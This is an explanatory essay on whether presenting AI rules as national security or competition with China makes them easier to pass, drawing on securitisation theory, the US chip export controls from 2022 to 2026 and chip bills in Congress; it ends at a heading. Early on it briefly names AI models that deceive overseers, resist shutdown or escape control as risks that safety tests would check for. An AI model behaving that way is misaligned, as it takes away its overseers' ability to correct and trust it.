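# Arguing for AI rules as national security or competition with China: does it make them easier to pass?

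## What it means to argue for AI rules as national security

Some people who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence cite the risk of accidents or discrimination. Since about 2022 many, most visibly in the United States, have cited national security or rivalry with China, partly because they expect those arguments to win votes that the others do not. If they are right, an advocate who worries mainly about accidents should still make the argument about China.

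Framing means choosing which aspect of an issue to stress, and so which problem a rule is presented as solving. Advocates care about framing because they think it affects a proposal's political feasibility, which is the chance that the people who must approve the proposal do so and that officials then carry it out.

American worry about competition from China in AI began shortly before the AI boom. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from Transformer, an online publication about AI, traces it to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the President and Congress and was led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not ready and asked for tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. Export controls require a government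 licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. The Biden administration imposed sweeping ones on advanced chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Four arguments for one rule

A proposed rule might require a company to test a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) and show the government the results before releasing it.

Advocates who use a safety framing argue that AI systems may cause serious harm or escape control. Rules based on this argument would test whether a model deceives its overseers or resists shutdown, and would apply equally to trusted American companies and hostile foreign ones, because an accident could happen at either.

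Ethics framing presents AI rules as protection against unfairness, discrimination, loss of privacy and other wrongs to people. Under this framing, the same duty means checking whether the model marks down job applicants of one race or leaks personal data. The people at risk have an obvious claim to see the results.

Under a security framing, the danger is that hostile states, terrorists or criminals may use AI against the country. Testers measure how much a model helps someone write malware or grow a pathogen. They probably need security clearances, and the results may stay secret.

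Competition framing means judging the duty by its effect on the American lead over China, and it can support either side. A supporter might say that foreign customers will prefer American models that a credible body has checked. An opponent will say that each month of testing gives Chinese developers more time to catch up. Opponents made that argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. Transformer reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI."

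The national security framing affects the content of a rule, including what testers look for and who reads their findings. A bill that starts as a safety measure may end up covering fewer dangers if its drafters focus on security.

The line between safety and security is still blurry. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) traces how "AI safety" widened. An early research agenda, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", focused on accidents and treated protection against malicious people as a separate but related field, while the International AI Safety Report of 2025 counts malicious use, such as cyber attacks, among safety risks. "AI security" has also widened. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) uses it for guarding model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), checking whether models make cyber attacks easier and containing AI agents that might turn malicious, and notes that some writers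 stretch it to national security strategy in general. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons therefore fits under either term, though the reasons for it differ, since a safety advocate would want the test even with no enemy in sight.

The vocabulary is an even less reliable guide across borders. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words cluster around "safety" in official texts from 2023 to 2025. The word most closely associated with it was "health" in European Union documents, "robustness" in American ones and "stability" in Chinese ones. The Chinese term, *anquan*, covers both safety and security. Their evidence concerns wording, not what regulators do, but it suggests that two governments that both favour "AI safety" may not want the same rule.

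Politicians run security and competition arguments together, but the two can lead to different policies. A security argument is about guarding against a threat, and tends to lead to restrictions such as licences, secrecy and controls on who gets the technology. A competition argument is about winning a contest, so the policies that follow depend on how the speaker thinks one wins. The Biden administration and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, both wanted to beat China but drew opposite conclusions about exports. The administration thought the United States would win by denying China advanced chips. Sacks held that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", and that having Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to build its own.

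Companies have an interest in keeping the two arguments combined. When the government asked for views on its AI Action Plan in 2025, Amazon replied that "economic and national security interests" were best served by open markets and policies that encourage technological dynamism. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes that reply and others like it, argues that once policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, they create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation." The logic seems right, though some measures satisfy both arguments. For example, requiring developers to protect their model weights against theft keeps the models from both Beijing and criminals.

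### Securitisation

The Copenhagen School of international relations scholars uses the term "securitisation" for persuading an audience that an issue threatens survival and so justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who belong to the school, set out the theory most fully in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*.

Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes how an issue becomes a matter of security. Most issues begin outside politics. Some become political, which means that governments debate them and spend money on them under the normal rules. An issue moves beyond that when a person with authority, usually a minister or another member of the elite, declares that something valuable (the "referent object") cannot survive a particular threat. The referent object is often the state, but it may be an economy or a national identity.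 The speaker also says that the danger is urgent and normal procedure too slow, and asks for special powers. These claims are only a "securitising move" until the relevant audience accepts them. The explainer notes that traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism, but since 2001 governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war. The theory does not address whether a threat is real.

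Buzan and his co-authors held that presenting an issue as a security threat succeeds only if an audience accepts it, but they said little about who that audience is or how an observer could tell. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* suggests looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose agreement empowers someone to act, and it distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate. Its example is Tony Blair, who in 2003 failed to win over British public opinion on invading Iraq but still won Parliament's vote. For AI rules, the enabling audience may be a few dozen officials for an export rule or a committee chairman for a bill, so a framing could succeed even if most voters have never heard of it. One scholar has proposed treating a change of policy as the sign that an audience has accepted a threat, but that doesn't work here because the change of policy is what needs explaining.

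McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, raises a different objection: the theory focuses on leaders' speeches at dramatic moments and overlooks how routine bureaucratic practice can gradually turn an issue into a security matter. Chip licensing looks like a good example, because an office that adds items to a control list year after year can turn a commercial product into a strategic one without anyone declaring an emergency.

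Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded twenty-five American texts by government bodies, technical organisations and the press, and found two ways of talking about AI as a security issue. Threat-based language describes an adversary and proposes exceptional measures, while risk-based language describes a diffuse danger and proposes precaution under fairly ordinary regulation. They class the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on AI as threat-based and count 696 references to China in it. Passages about militarisation made up 10.67% of everything they coded in that report, and passages about regulation made up 3.34%. In President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. The contrast is large, but the two documents had different purposes, and a commission on national security would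 almost inevitably discuss the military.

More importantly for anyone drafting a rule, they argue that much AI regulation needs no securitisation. Biden's order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that drug makers and aircraft manufacturers have similar duties under normal politics. They think securitisation would probably have to come first if the government were to register, monitor and control every system above some level of capability. A testing duty like the one described above is close to ordinary regulation, so an advocate who presents it as a matter of national survival may be taking on the drawbacks of securitisation for a rule that could have passed without it.

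*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) suggests that the national security argument will also work better for some kinds of AI than for others. People who use an AI product every day can weigh an alarming story about it against their own experience. They have no such experience of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical future system able to do most of what people can. When a government classifies AI development, it deliberately keeps the public from gaining that experience. This argument is theoretical and not backed by an experiment, but it fits the fact that talk of security is often about AGI and seldom about the chatbots voters use.

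Anton Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, treats securitisation as a spectrum, with the Manhattan Project at one end and the internet near the other. He doubts that AI must move towards the Manhattan Project end, and he thinks several groups gain from predicting that it will. Leading developers would get protection from new rivals, defence firms would get contracts, and safety advocates would get a hearing from Republicans who have little interest in regulating a commercial technology. He argues that if enough of these people prepare for a securitised future, they bring it about. He expects the harms to include secrecy that shuts out independent experts and democratic scrutiny, and he calls the process irreversible.

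### How a framing can change a proposal's path

An argument can help a rule pass by changing people's minds. Framing the rule as national security can also change who decides on it, and under which law, without changing anyone's opinion.

In Congress, a bill's subject determines which committee receives it, and most bills die in committee because the chairman never calls a vote. A duty to test AI models, written as a consumer protection measure, goes to the Energy and Commerce Committee in the House and the Commerce Committee in the Senate. If the sponsor rewrites it as a condition for exporting models, it goes to House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking instead. If the sponsor makes it a condition for selling to the Pentagon, it goes to the Armed Services committees. The sponsor can therefore move the bill to a different chairman without changing anyone's view of testing, but doing so narrows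 the duty. A condition on Pentagon sales, for example, binds military suppliers but not companies that sell only to the public.

A President may not need Congress if an existing statute already grants the power, and American security statutes grant broad powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for national security or foreign policy reasons, and it exempts the department from most of the general law on public comments and court challenges to agency rules. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Biden's reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. Congress has passed no similarly broad law for models that might escape their makers' control, so an official who fears that outcome has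 a strong reason to describe it as a defence or export problem.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department's "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", issued in January 2025, extended hardware controls into a wider regime that used chip performance and the amount of training computation to mark the boundary of "frontier" AI. The paper argues that such regimes give agenda-setting power to the companies that own the infrastructure. Executive orders are also quick to issue but easy for the next President to revoke, as Trump did with Biden's AI order on his first day in office.

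Members of Congress attach other measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence bill, which has passed every year for more than six decades. A sponsor first gets the text into the House or Senate version, or persuades the negotiators to add it to the final one. After that, opponents can defeat it on the floor only by voting against the whole defence bill, which few want to do. The Export Control Reform Act became law this way. A provision about Chinese access to American AI fits in a defence bill, unlike one about biased hiring software. But the negotiators can still remove anything that a powerful committee chairman or the White House dislikes, even if it is labelled a security measure.

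The framing also affects who lobbies. Every large developer would have to spend money and time on a testing duty, so they share a reason to resist it. Chip controls first affect the companies that sell chips, and they divide the industry. Nvidia called them "misguided", and the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among others, opposed tightening them. Anthropic, which develops models and does not sell chips, called for stricter ones. Security arguments also attract institutions that would have little to say about discrimination in hiring. According to Transformer, two research organisations, the RAND Corporation and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, apparently shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China.

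### The claim, and four questions to put to it

The claim is that AI rules are easier to pass when supporters present them as national security or competition with China rather than as safety or ethics. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America (and a different person from David Sacks), made a strong version of this claim when she told Transformer about an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

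Sacks's claim has some support. The chip controls were a drastic intervention in a profitable trade, and the government adopted them without a new act of Congress. The Pentagon's request for AI money more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, from roughly $800m to $1.8bn, while the companies selling to it warned of China. OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than thirty times and tied every proposal to it, including looser copyright rules for training data. Still, most of these measures are spending or deregulation. Sacks was a critic asking whose agendas the rivalry serves, and "anything" includes the removal of rules.

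In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht recalls that in 2023 politicians knew that they knew little about AI. An advocate could make the case "about national security" to a conservative and about reining in big technology companies to a liberal, and both were hearing it for the first time. He argues that this stopped working once politicians had formed views and the rules had acquired a Democratic reputation. A Republican who hears the new argument now asks whether this is what the other side wanted last year. Renaming safety as security does not answer that question unless the agenda changes too, and Leicht notes that adding secure data centres and tough export controls to the old programme did not remove its Democratic reputation.

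Leicht sees another route in what people in Washington call the "Secret Congress", the bipartisan bills that pass because few people are paying attention. A slightly different pitch to each party can work there, but only for a measure that imposes little burden. If a rule would seriously hurt an industry or a President's agenda, somebody gains by publicizing it. Leicht argues from political experience and gives no count of bills. But if he is right, Sacks's remark holds only for measures that are new, impose little burden, or already match what the governing party wants.

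Choosing between them takes cases, and each case has to answer four questions.

A rule counts as adopted only if officials carry it out. Speeches, hearings and introduced bills do not count.

A licence requirement on chip sales to China binds sellers and foreign buyers, but it does not require American developers to test their models. A supporter of testing who counts it as a victory has changed their goal as well as their argument.

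Executive powers let governments adopt security rules quickly and also cancel them quickly. This seems to conflict with Leicht's belief that securitisation cannot be reversed, but both may be true if the secrecy and the defence contracts remain after a rule is cancelled.

A measure defended on security grounds may pass for other reasons. It may have cost little, a large company may have wanted it, or its supporters may have held the relevant offices. Several of the officials behind the 2022 chip controls, for example, had worked together before. Advocates also tend to use the security argument where it already fits, on chips more than on hiring software, so a high success rate might reflect the choice of measures. The most informative cases are those where the argument changed while the rule stayed much the same, or where both sides invoked China.

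## The chip export controls of October 2022 and their later reversals

The chip controls are the best evidence for Samm Sacks's remark that the word "China" gets things done in Washington. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for sending China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips, and it said it would refuse most applications. Over the next four years officials tightened the controls, loosened them and then tightened some of them again, saying throughout that they were keeping the United States ahead of China.

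### Who wrote the rule, and how

The first Trump administration worked out the legal method for the controls. In 2019 it barred American companies from supplying Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, without a licence, but many kept supplying it from outside the United States. In 2020 the administration turned to the obscure foreign direct product rule, which extends American control to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that analysts outside government saw what this made possible. Chris McGuire, then head of research at the National Security Commission on AI, recalled realising that the chip supply chain had a "chokepoint" and that the government now had the tools to cut China off.

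At Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Jason Matheny then ran, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports calling for tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment. By the end of 2021 all four had joined the Biden administration. They had instructions from the transition to start work on chipmaking equipment, and they extended the plan to AI chips. Chhabra, at the National Security Council, got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that the team took the existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go."

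Biden had approved the plan by early 2022, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make much of the chipmaking equipment, were going slowly. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August, and China responded with missile tests and almost two hundred military flights near the island. One former official said this created an "enabling environment". The same month, the administration privately told Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, that it needed a licence to sell its two best chips to China. The crisis seems to have affected the timing more than the decision, since the president and the relevant departments were already persuaded.

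The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the bureau relied on the act's exemption from advance public comment and added that the rule was exempt anyway because it concerned a military or foreign affairs function. The public could comment until 12 December, two months after the first parts took effect. The act also has a slower procedure for emerging technologies that includes a comment period, but the bureau declined to use it for chipmaking equipment because of "the urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions".

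Securitisation theory would predict claiming urgency to skip a procedure. But Congress had written the main exemption into law four years earlier, so the bureau did not have to convince anyone that the country's survival was at stake.

Allied governments were harder to persuade. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to follow in January 2023, after the United States had acted alone, and their rules stayed looser than the American ones. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo told The Wire China that Japan wanted to keep AI out of the Chinese military, but that its government had also decided it could bear the lost sales but not a conflict with Washington.

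### How much of it was worry about AI

The bureau gave military reasons for the rule. It said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and improve its electronic warfare. It also said China was using AI to track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights", which is an ethical argument directed at a foreign government. None of its reasons concerned accidents or AI systems that escape control.

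Some of the people behind the rule had thought about those dangers. Transformer, citing WIRED, reports that Matheny had studied existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It also reports that the Biden strategy came partly from the belief that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that a general concern in 2021 and 2022 with preventing misuse of advanced AI turned into a concern that China would misuse it.

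This may be right, but the evidence is thin. One official's earlier job does not establish his motive, let alone a president's, and an official who cared only about Chinese missiles would have wanted much the same rule. Transformer itself reports that senior officials became much more worried about AGI after ChatGPT came out, which was after the rule. Transformer discloses that its main funder, then called Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET.

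The security argument helped pass a limit on Chinese computing power, but the rule placed no duty on American AI developers. People who feared that a Chinese laboratory would build dangerous AI first could count it as a gain, while those who feared an accident at an American laboratory gained very little. They would benefit more if weaker Chinese competition made American companies more careful, but the rule did not require this.

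### The threshold

A licence requirement needs a definition of a powerful chip. The 2022 rule covered a chip if it passed two tests.

The first test measures computing power by multiplying the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip is working on. A chip meets the test if the result is 4,800 or more. Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, because a chip can typically do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. In the bureau's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. The bureau now calls this quantity total processing performance, or TPP.

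The second test is whether the chip can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow connections leave many of those chips idle.

The bureau uses the highest speed that the manufacturer advertises, excluding any speed gained by skipping the zeros in a calculation, which some chips can do. Manufacturers often quote the speed these chips reach when half the numbers are zeros. For the H200, Nvidia advertises about 1,980 trillion operations a second at 16 bits on this basis, so the bureau counts about 990.

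| Nvidia chip | Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | Multiplied by 16 | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 4% above |
| H20 | about 148 | about 2,370 | about half |
| H200 | about 990 | about 15,800 | more than three times |

The A100 and H200 speeds come from Nvidia's specifications, and the H20 speed is the one analysts usually give. The H200 speed can be checked independently against a TechCrunch estimate, repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or about 16,000 TPP each.

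The A100 was Nvidia's leading chip when Biden's officials were drafting the rule, and they set the threshold just below its performance. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 for the Chinese market. It had the same computing power as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, slow enough to pass the second test. A similar chip, the H800, replaced the H100. Nvidia could sell both in China without a licence until October 2023, when the bureau dropped the data test and began requiring one. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had far less computing power.

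This pattern explains why the controls hurt Nvidia less than the word "ban" suggests. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, though China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13%. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to train the models that startled American markets in early 2025. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that the controls did limit Chinese companies' computing power but did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors.

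### From refusal to permission

Biden had told his staff to be "surgical", and his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, spoke of a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies. But Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the controls spread over large parts of the chip industry. The widest was the diffusion rule, which the bureau issued in January 2025, in the administration's last days, because officials feared that China was getting chips through third countries.

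The diffusion rule would have applied to the whole world. Programmable Mutter's *America's Plan to Control Global AI* describes three groups of countries: close allies, which could buy chips fairly freely; China and some others, which remained under severe restrictions; and a large group in between. The rule also required licences for exporting the weights of certain models. This was the only part of the chip controls aimed at AI models themselves, and so the closest to a duty on their developers. Nvidia complained that officials had drafted the rule "in secret and without proper legislative review", which also fairly describes how they made the 2022 rule.

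In May 2025 the bureau, now under Trump, announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would write a replacement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from industry and allied governments. The replacement took a year and a half, during which the diffusion rule remained in the regulations but went unenforced, and no one ever had to comply with the control on model weights.

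The Trump administration reversed its policy on Nvidia's H20 chip within a few months. The chip was well under the 4,800 threshold, so in April 2025 the administration imposed a separate licence requirement that stopped sales to China and left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. In August it let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. Former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, calling the reversal "a strategic misstep".

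In December 2025 the administration went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for a 25% fee. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* explains that the legal change behind this was a January 2026 rule, which replaced the presumption that the department would refuse a licence with a case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a licence, so Trump's officials approved sales under the same power that Biden's officials had used to refuse them.

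On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 act to make the licence records public. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million chips made by Nvidia and its competitor AMD, and the bureau had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, between December 2025 and May 2026. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. McGuire, who had helped to prepare the original controls, called these companies' 31% share of the approved chips "astonishing".

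The permission changed American policy a great deal but, at least by the summer of 2026, had hardly changed how many H200s China could use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, confirm that none of the chips had left by May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since said that it stopped shipping H200s to China.

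### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. An October 2023 rule forbade exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but it did not expressly cover a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and rented out computing time. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres there served Chinese customers.

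The replacement for the diffusion rule dealt with this. It took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Mast released the licence records. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that the data centre receiving them will provide more than 12 million TPP, the computing power of about 750 H200s, to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit applies to linked data centres taken together, and the rule covers foreign operators as well as American exporters. It also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for those going to American companies, and it formally abolishes most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights.

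The department had earlier cleared Tencent to buy two hundred times the number of chips that now triggers a licence requirement when a Chinese company rents them abroad. The rules do not contradict each other, since buying and renting both require a licence, but it is hard to find one view of the Chinese threat that explains both the approval and the threshold.

Part of the explanation may be that different officials made the two decisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their rules, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the statement as a sign that the agencies disagreed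 about issuing this one. The timing suggests that politics also played a part. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy, and Democrats had just won both houses of Congress.

### Two ways to beat China

People who want to deny China chips argue that training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts it at roughly 25,000 chips for GPT-4 in 2023 and perhaps millions for a single model by 2030. The United States and its allies control the best chips and the machines that make them. If they withhold both, the argument goes, the gap in computing power will grow and the United States will reach the most powerful AI first. Sullivan argued that frontier AI will bring military and intelligence advantages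 that the country "should never surrender". Anthropic agrees, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it gets powerful AI first. Chhabra, who now works there, said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that hardware would be the American advantage "for the next several years".

David Sacks and Nvidia expect a ban to help Chinese chipmakers, whose extra sales would go towards developing their next generation of chips. Those chips may then compete with Nvidia's in other countries. If China buys American chips, its developers keep writing software for them and the United States keeps the revenue, and perhaps some leverage. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that Huang used a similar argument to persuade Trump to drop the H20 ban.

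Both sides have a commercial interest in their conclusion, though that doesn't make either argument wrong. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need chips, and Nvidia sells the chips.

A weak point of the American-technology argument is that China wants to make its own chips anyway. Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden, told The Wire China that selling chips gives Beijing a "bridge" between its present shortage and its long-term goal. If she is right, China would depend on American chips only until its own factories catch up, and Chinese laboratories would have trained their models in the meantime. Denying China chips delays it, but the delay matters much less if Chinese companies use it to build a rival industry, or if they can come close to American models with fewer chips, as DeepSeek did.

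The value of a few years' lead over China depends on what happens in those years. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) argued that the right policy depends on how close superintelligence is. If AI far beyond human ability is close, even a short delay to China could matter enormously. If it is not, strict controls may fail while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. The article's judgment that progress had reached a plateau now looks wrong, but its conditional argument still stands. The two administrations' beliefs fit that argument fairly well. Several of Biden's senior officials thought AGI might come soon, while Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

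The two sides disagree about chips largely because they disagree about how fast AI and Chinese chipmakers are improving, and invoking competition with China does not help answer either question.

### What the shared argument did settle

The argument about China doesn't seem to have decided policy by itself, because people who all accepted it chose very different policies: a refusal to sell chips in 2022, a worldwide licensing plan in January 2025, sales for a fee later that year, and a new limit on rented chips in 2026.

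The fees are especially hard to explain by either version of the argument. If an H20 in a Chinese data centre threatens the United States, Nvidia's paying the Treasury 15% does not reduce the threat. If selling H20s keeps China dependent, a fee discourages those sales. The Wire China's sources give a simpler explanation, that the second Trump administration treated controls as something to trade in its negotiations with Beijing, and that Huang had found a way to deal with the president directly. Some doubted that there was any deliberate change of strategy. The National Security Council, which had driven the policy under Biden, had lost much of its staff, and one former official compared the result to building a nonproliferation regime "with no physicists".

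The shared argument narrowed the range of choices. Nvidia has sometimes rejected the security argument outright, as when a spokesperson compared its chips to airliners and pickup trucks. But the administration that wanted to sell chips kept the licence requirement, approved exceptions to it, and defended those exceptions as a way of winning. When the bureau announced the November 2026 rule, it promised both to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology and to protect that technology from threats to national security. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend since October 2022 towards wider controls, "albeit in fits and starts".

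The government's power to control AI chips has lasted through a change of party and looks secure, but how officials use it has depended on who they were and what else the president wanted from China at the time. Advocates who win a rule on national security grounds therefore get a licensing system run by people the next president will choose.

The November rule is also vulnerable. The bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, and WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control rented chips. It now controls them without a new law and, according to The National Law Review, even maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. A court might disagree, and a future president could withdraw the rule. The revised AI OVERWATCH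 Act, one of the bills that members of both parties want to add to the annual defence bill, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

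## The chip bills in Congress, 2025 and 2026

Lawmakers have twice tried to write chip controls into law through the annual defence bill. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, attached the GAIN AI Act to the bill, but negotiators removed it. In 2026 he and others proposed three bills, and by 3 December every lawmaker whose consent they needed had agreed to include them. The sponsors argued both times that American chips must not help China win the AI race, so that argument cannot explain why the second attempt got further.

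### The 2025 attempt

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced AI chips to China. The Senate put it in its version of the defence bill, but the House did not. Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* lists Microsoft among the supporters and Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association among the opponents. A rule giving American buyers priority would naturally divide buyers from sellers in this way.

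On 3 December 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and then met privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) quotes him telling reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", which is close to the principle of the GAIN AI Act. But he also said that restrictions had not slowed China and that Chinese customers would refuse weakened chips.

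Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) notes that Bloomberg reported the same day that Congress planned to drop the chip language, which Bloomberg called a win for Nvidia's lobbying. According to the journalist Maggie Eastland, the White House backed the lobbying.

GAIN AI was easier to drop because only the Senate had approved it, but that cannot be the whole explanation. The FIGHT China Act, which would have barred American funding for Chinese AI and quantum computing, was also only in the Senate version, yet the final bill, which Trump signed on 18 December, did limit American investment in Chinese technology. Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) explains that the bill wrote existing Treasury rules into law, with some changes, and added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the sectors they cover. Congress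 therefore accepted one measure against Chinese AI and rejected another in the same bill. The investment limits mostly continued current policy, while GAIN AI threatened the sales of a company whose chief executive could get a meeting with the president.

Members of Congress responded to the defeat with new bills almost at once. On 4 December six senators from both parties introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would have required the government, for at least 30 months, to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than those it already allowed. Within days the administration agreed to sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200. On 18 December, the day Trump signed the defence bill, Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House.

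### What the AI OVERWATCH Act requires

The fullest public texts are U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), the Senate bill of 30 April, and the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Mast's proposed addition to the House defence bill in June. They are nearly identical. Both apply to exports to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and divide data-centre chips into two tiers by total processing performance (TPP), the measure the Commerce Department already uses.

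| | Lower tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP of 21,000 or more, or of 4,800 or more if the chip first went on the market after 1 January 2026 |
| Nvidia example | H200 (about 15,800) | Blackwell, the generation after the H200 |
| Licences for China | Commerce refuses all of them until 14 days after it sends Congress a strategy report, then decides case by case | Commerce refuses all of them, with no end date |

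Lower TPP thresholds apply to chips that pack a lot of computing into a small area. The lower tier also includes chips with very fast memory or connections, so it would cover the H20 despite its low TPP.

The date in the top tier addresses Nvidia's practice of designing new chips to fit just under each limit. An Nvidia chip released in 2027 with a TPP of 20,000 would fall below the main threshold but still be barred from China.

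The bill would also cancel every existing licence to sell these chips to Chinese companies, including the approvals for the H200. The administration would decide how long the freeze on new licences lasted. The strategy report, which the bill calls the "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", has no deadline, so a Commerce Secretary who wanted to resume H200 sales could send it within weeks. Among other things, the Secretary must determine whether China would slow its own chip industry if it could buy American chips. Nvidia and its critics disagree about this, and the bill leaves the decision to the department that approved the sales.

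After the freeze, Commerce would have to give two congressional committees at least 30 days' notice before approving a licence. It would also have to certify that the buyer does not help the Chinese military or intelligence services, that the sale would not shrink the American lead in computing power, and that it would not leave American buyers short of chips. The last condition keeps some of the GAIN AI Act.

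Mast's version would also let Congress block a sale by enacting a joint resolution. This power is weak because the president can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The Senate text does not include this power.

Both versions loosen one control by letting American companies that the government designates as trusted send chips to their own data centres in most other countries without a licence. To qualify, companies would have to keep most of their computing power in the United States, limit ownership from hostile countries to 10%, check who their customers are and submit to annual audits. This exemption would suit large American cloud companies and probably makes the bill easier for them to accept.

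### The other bills

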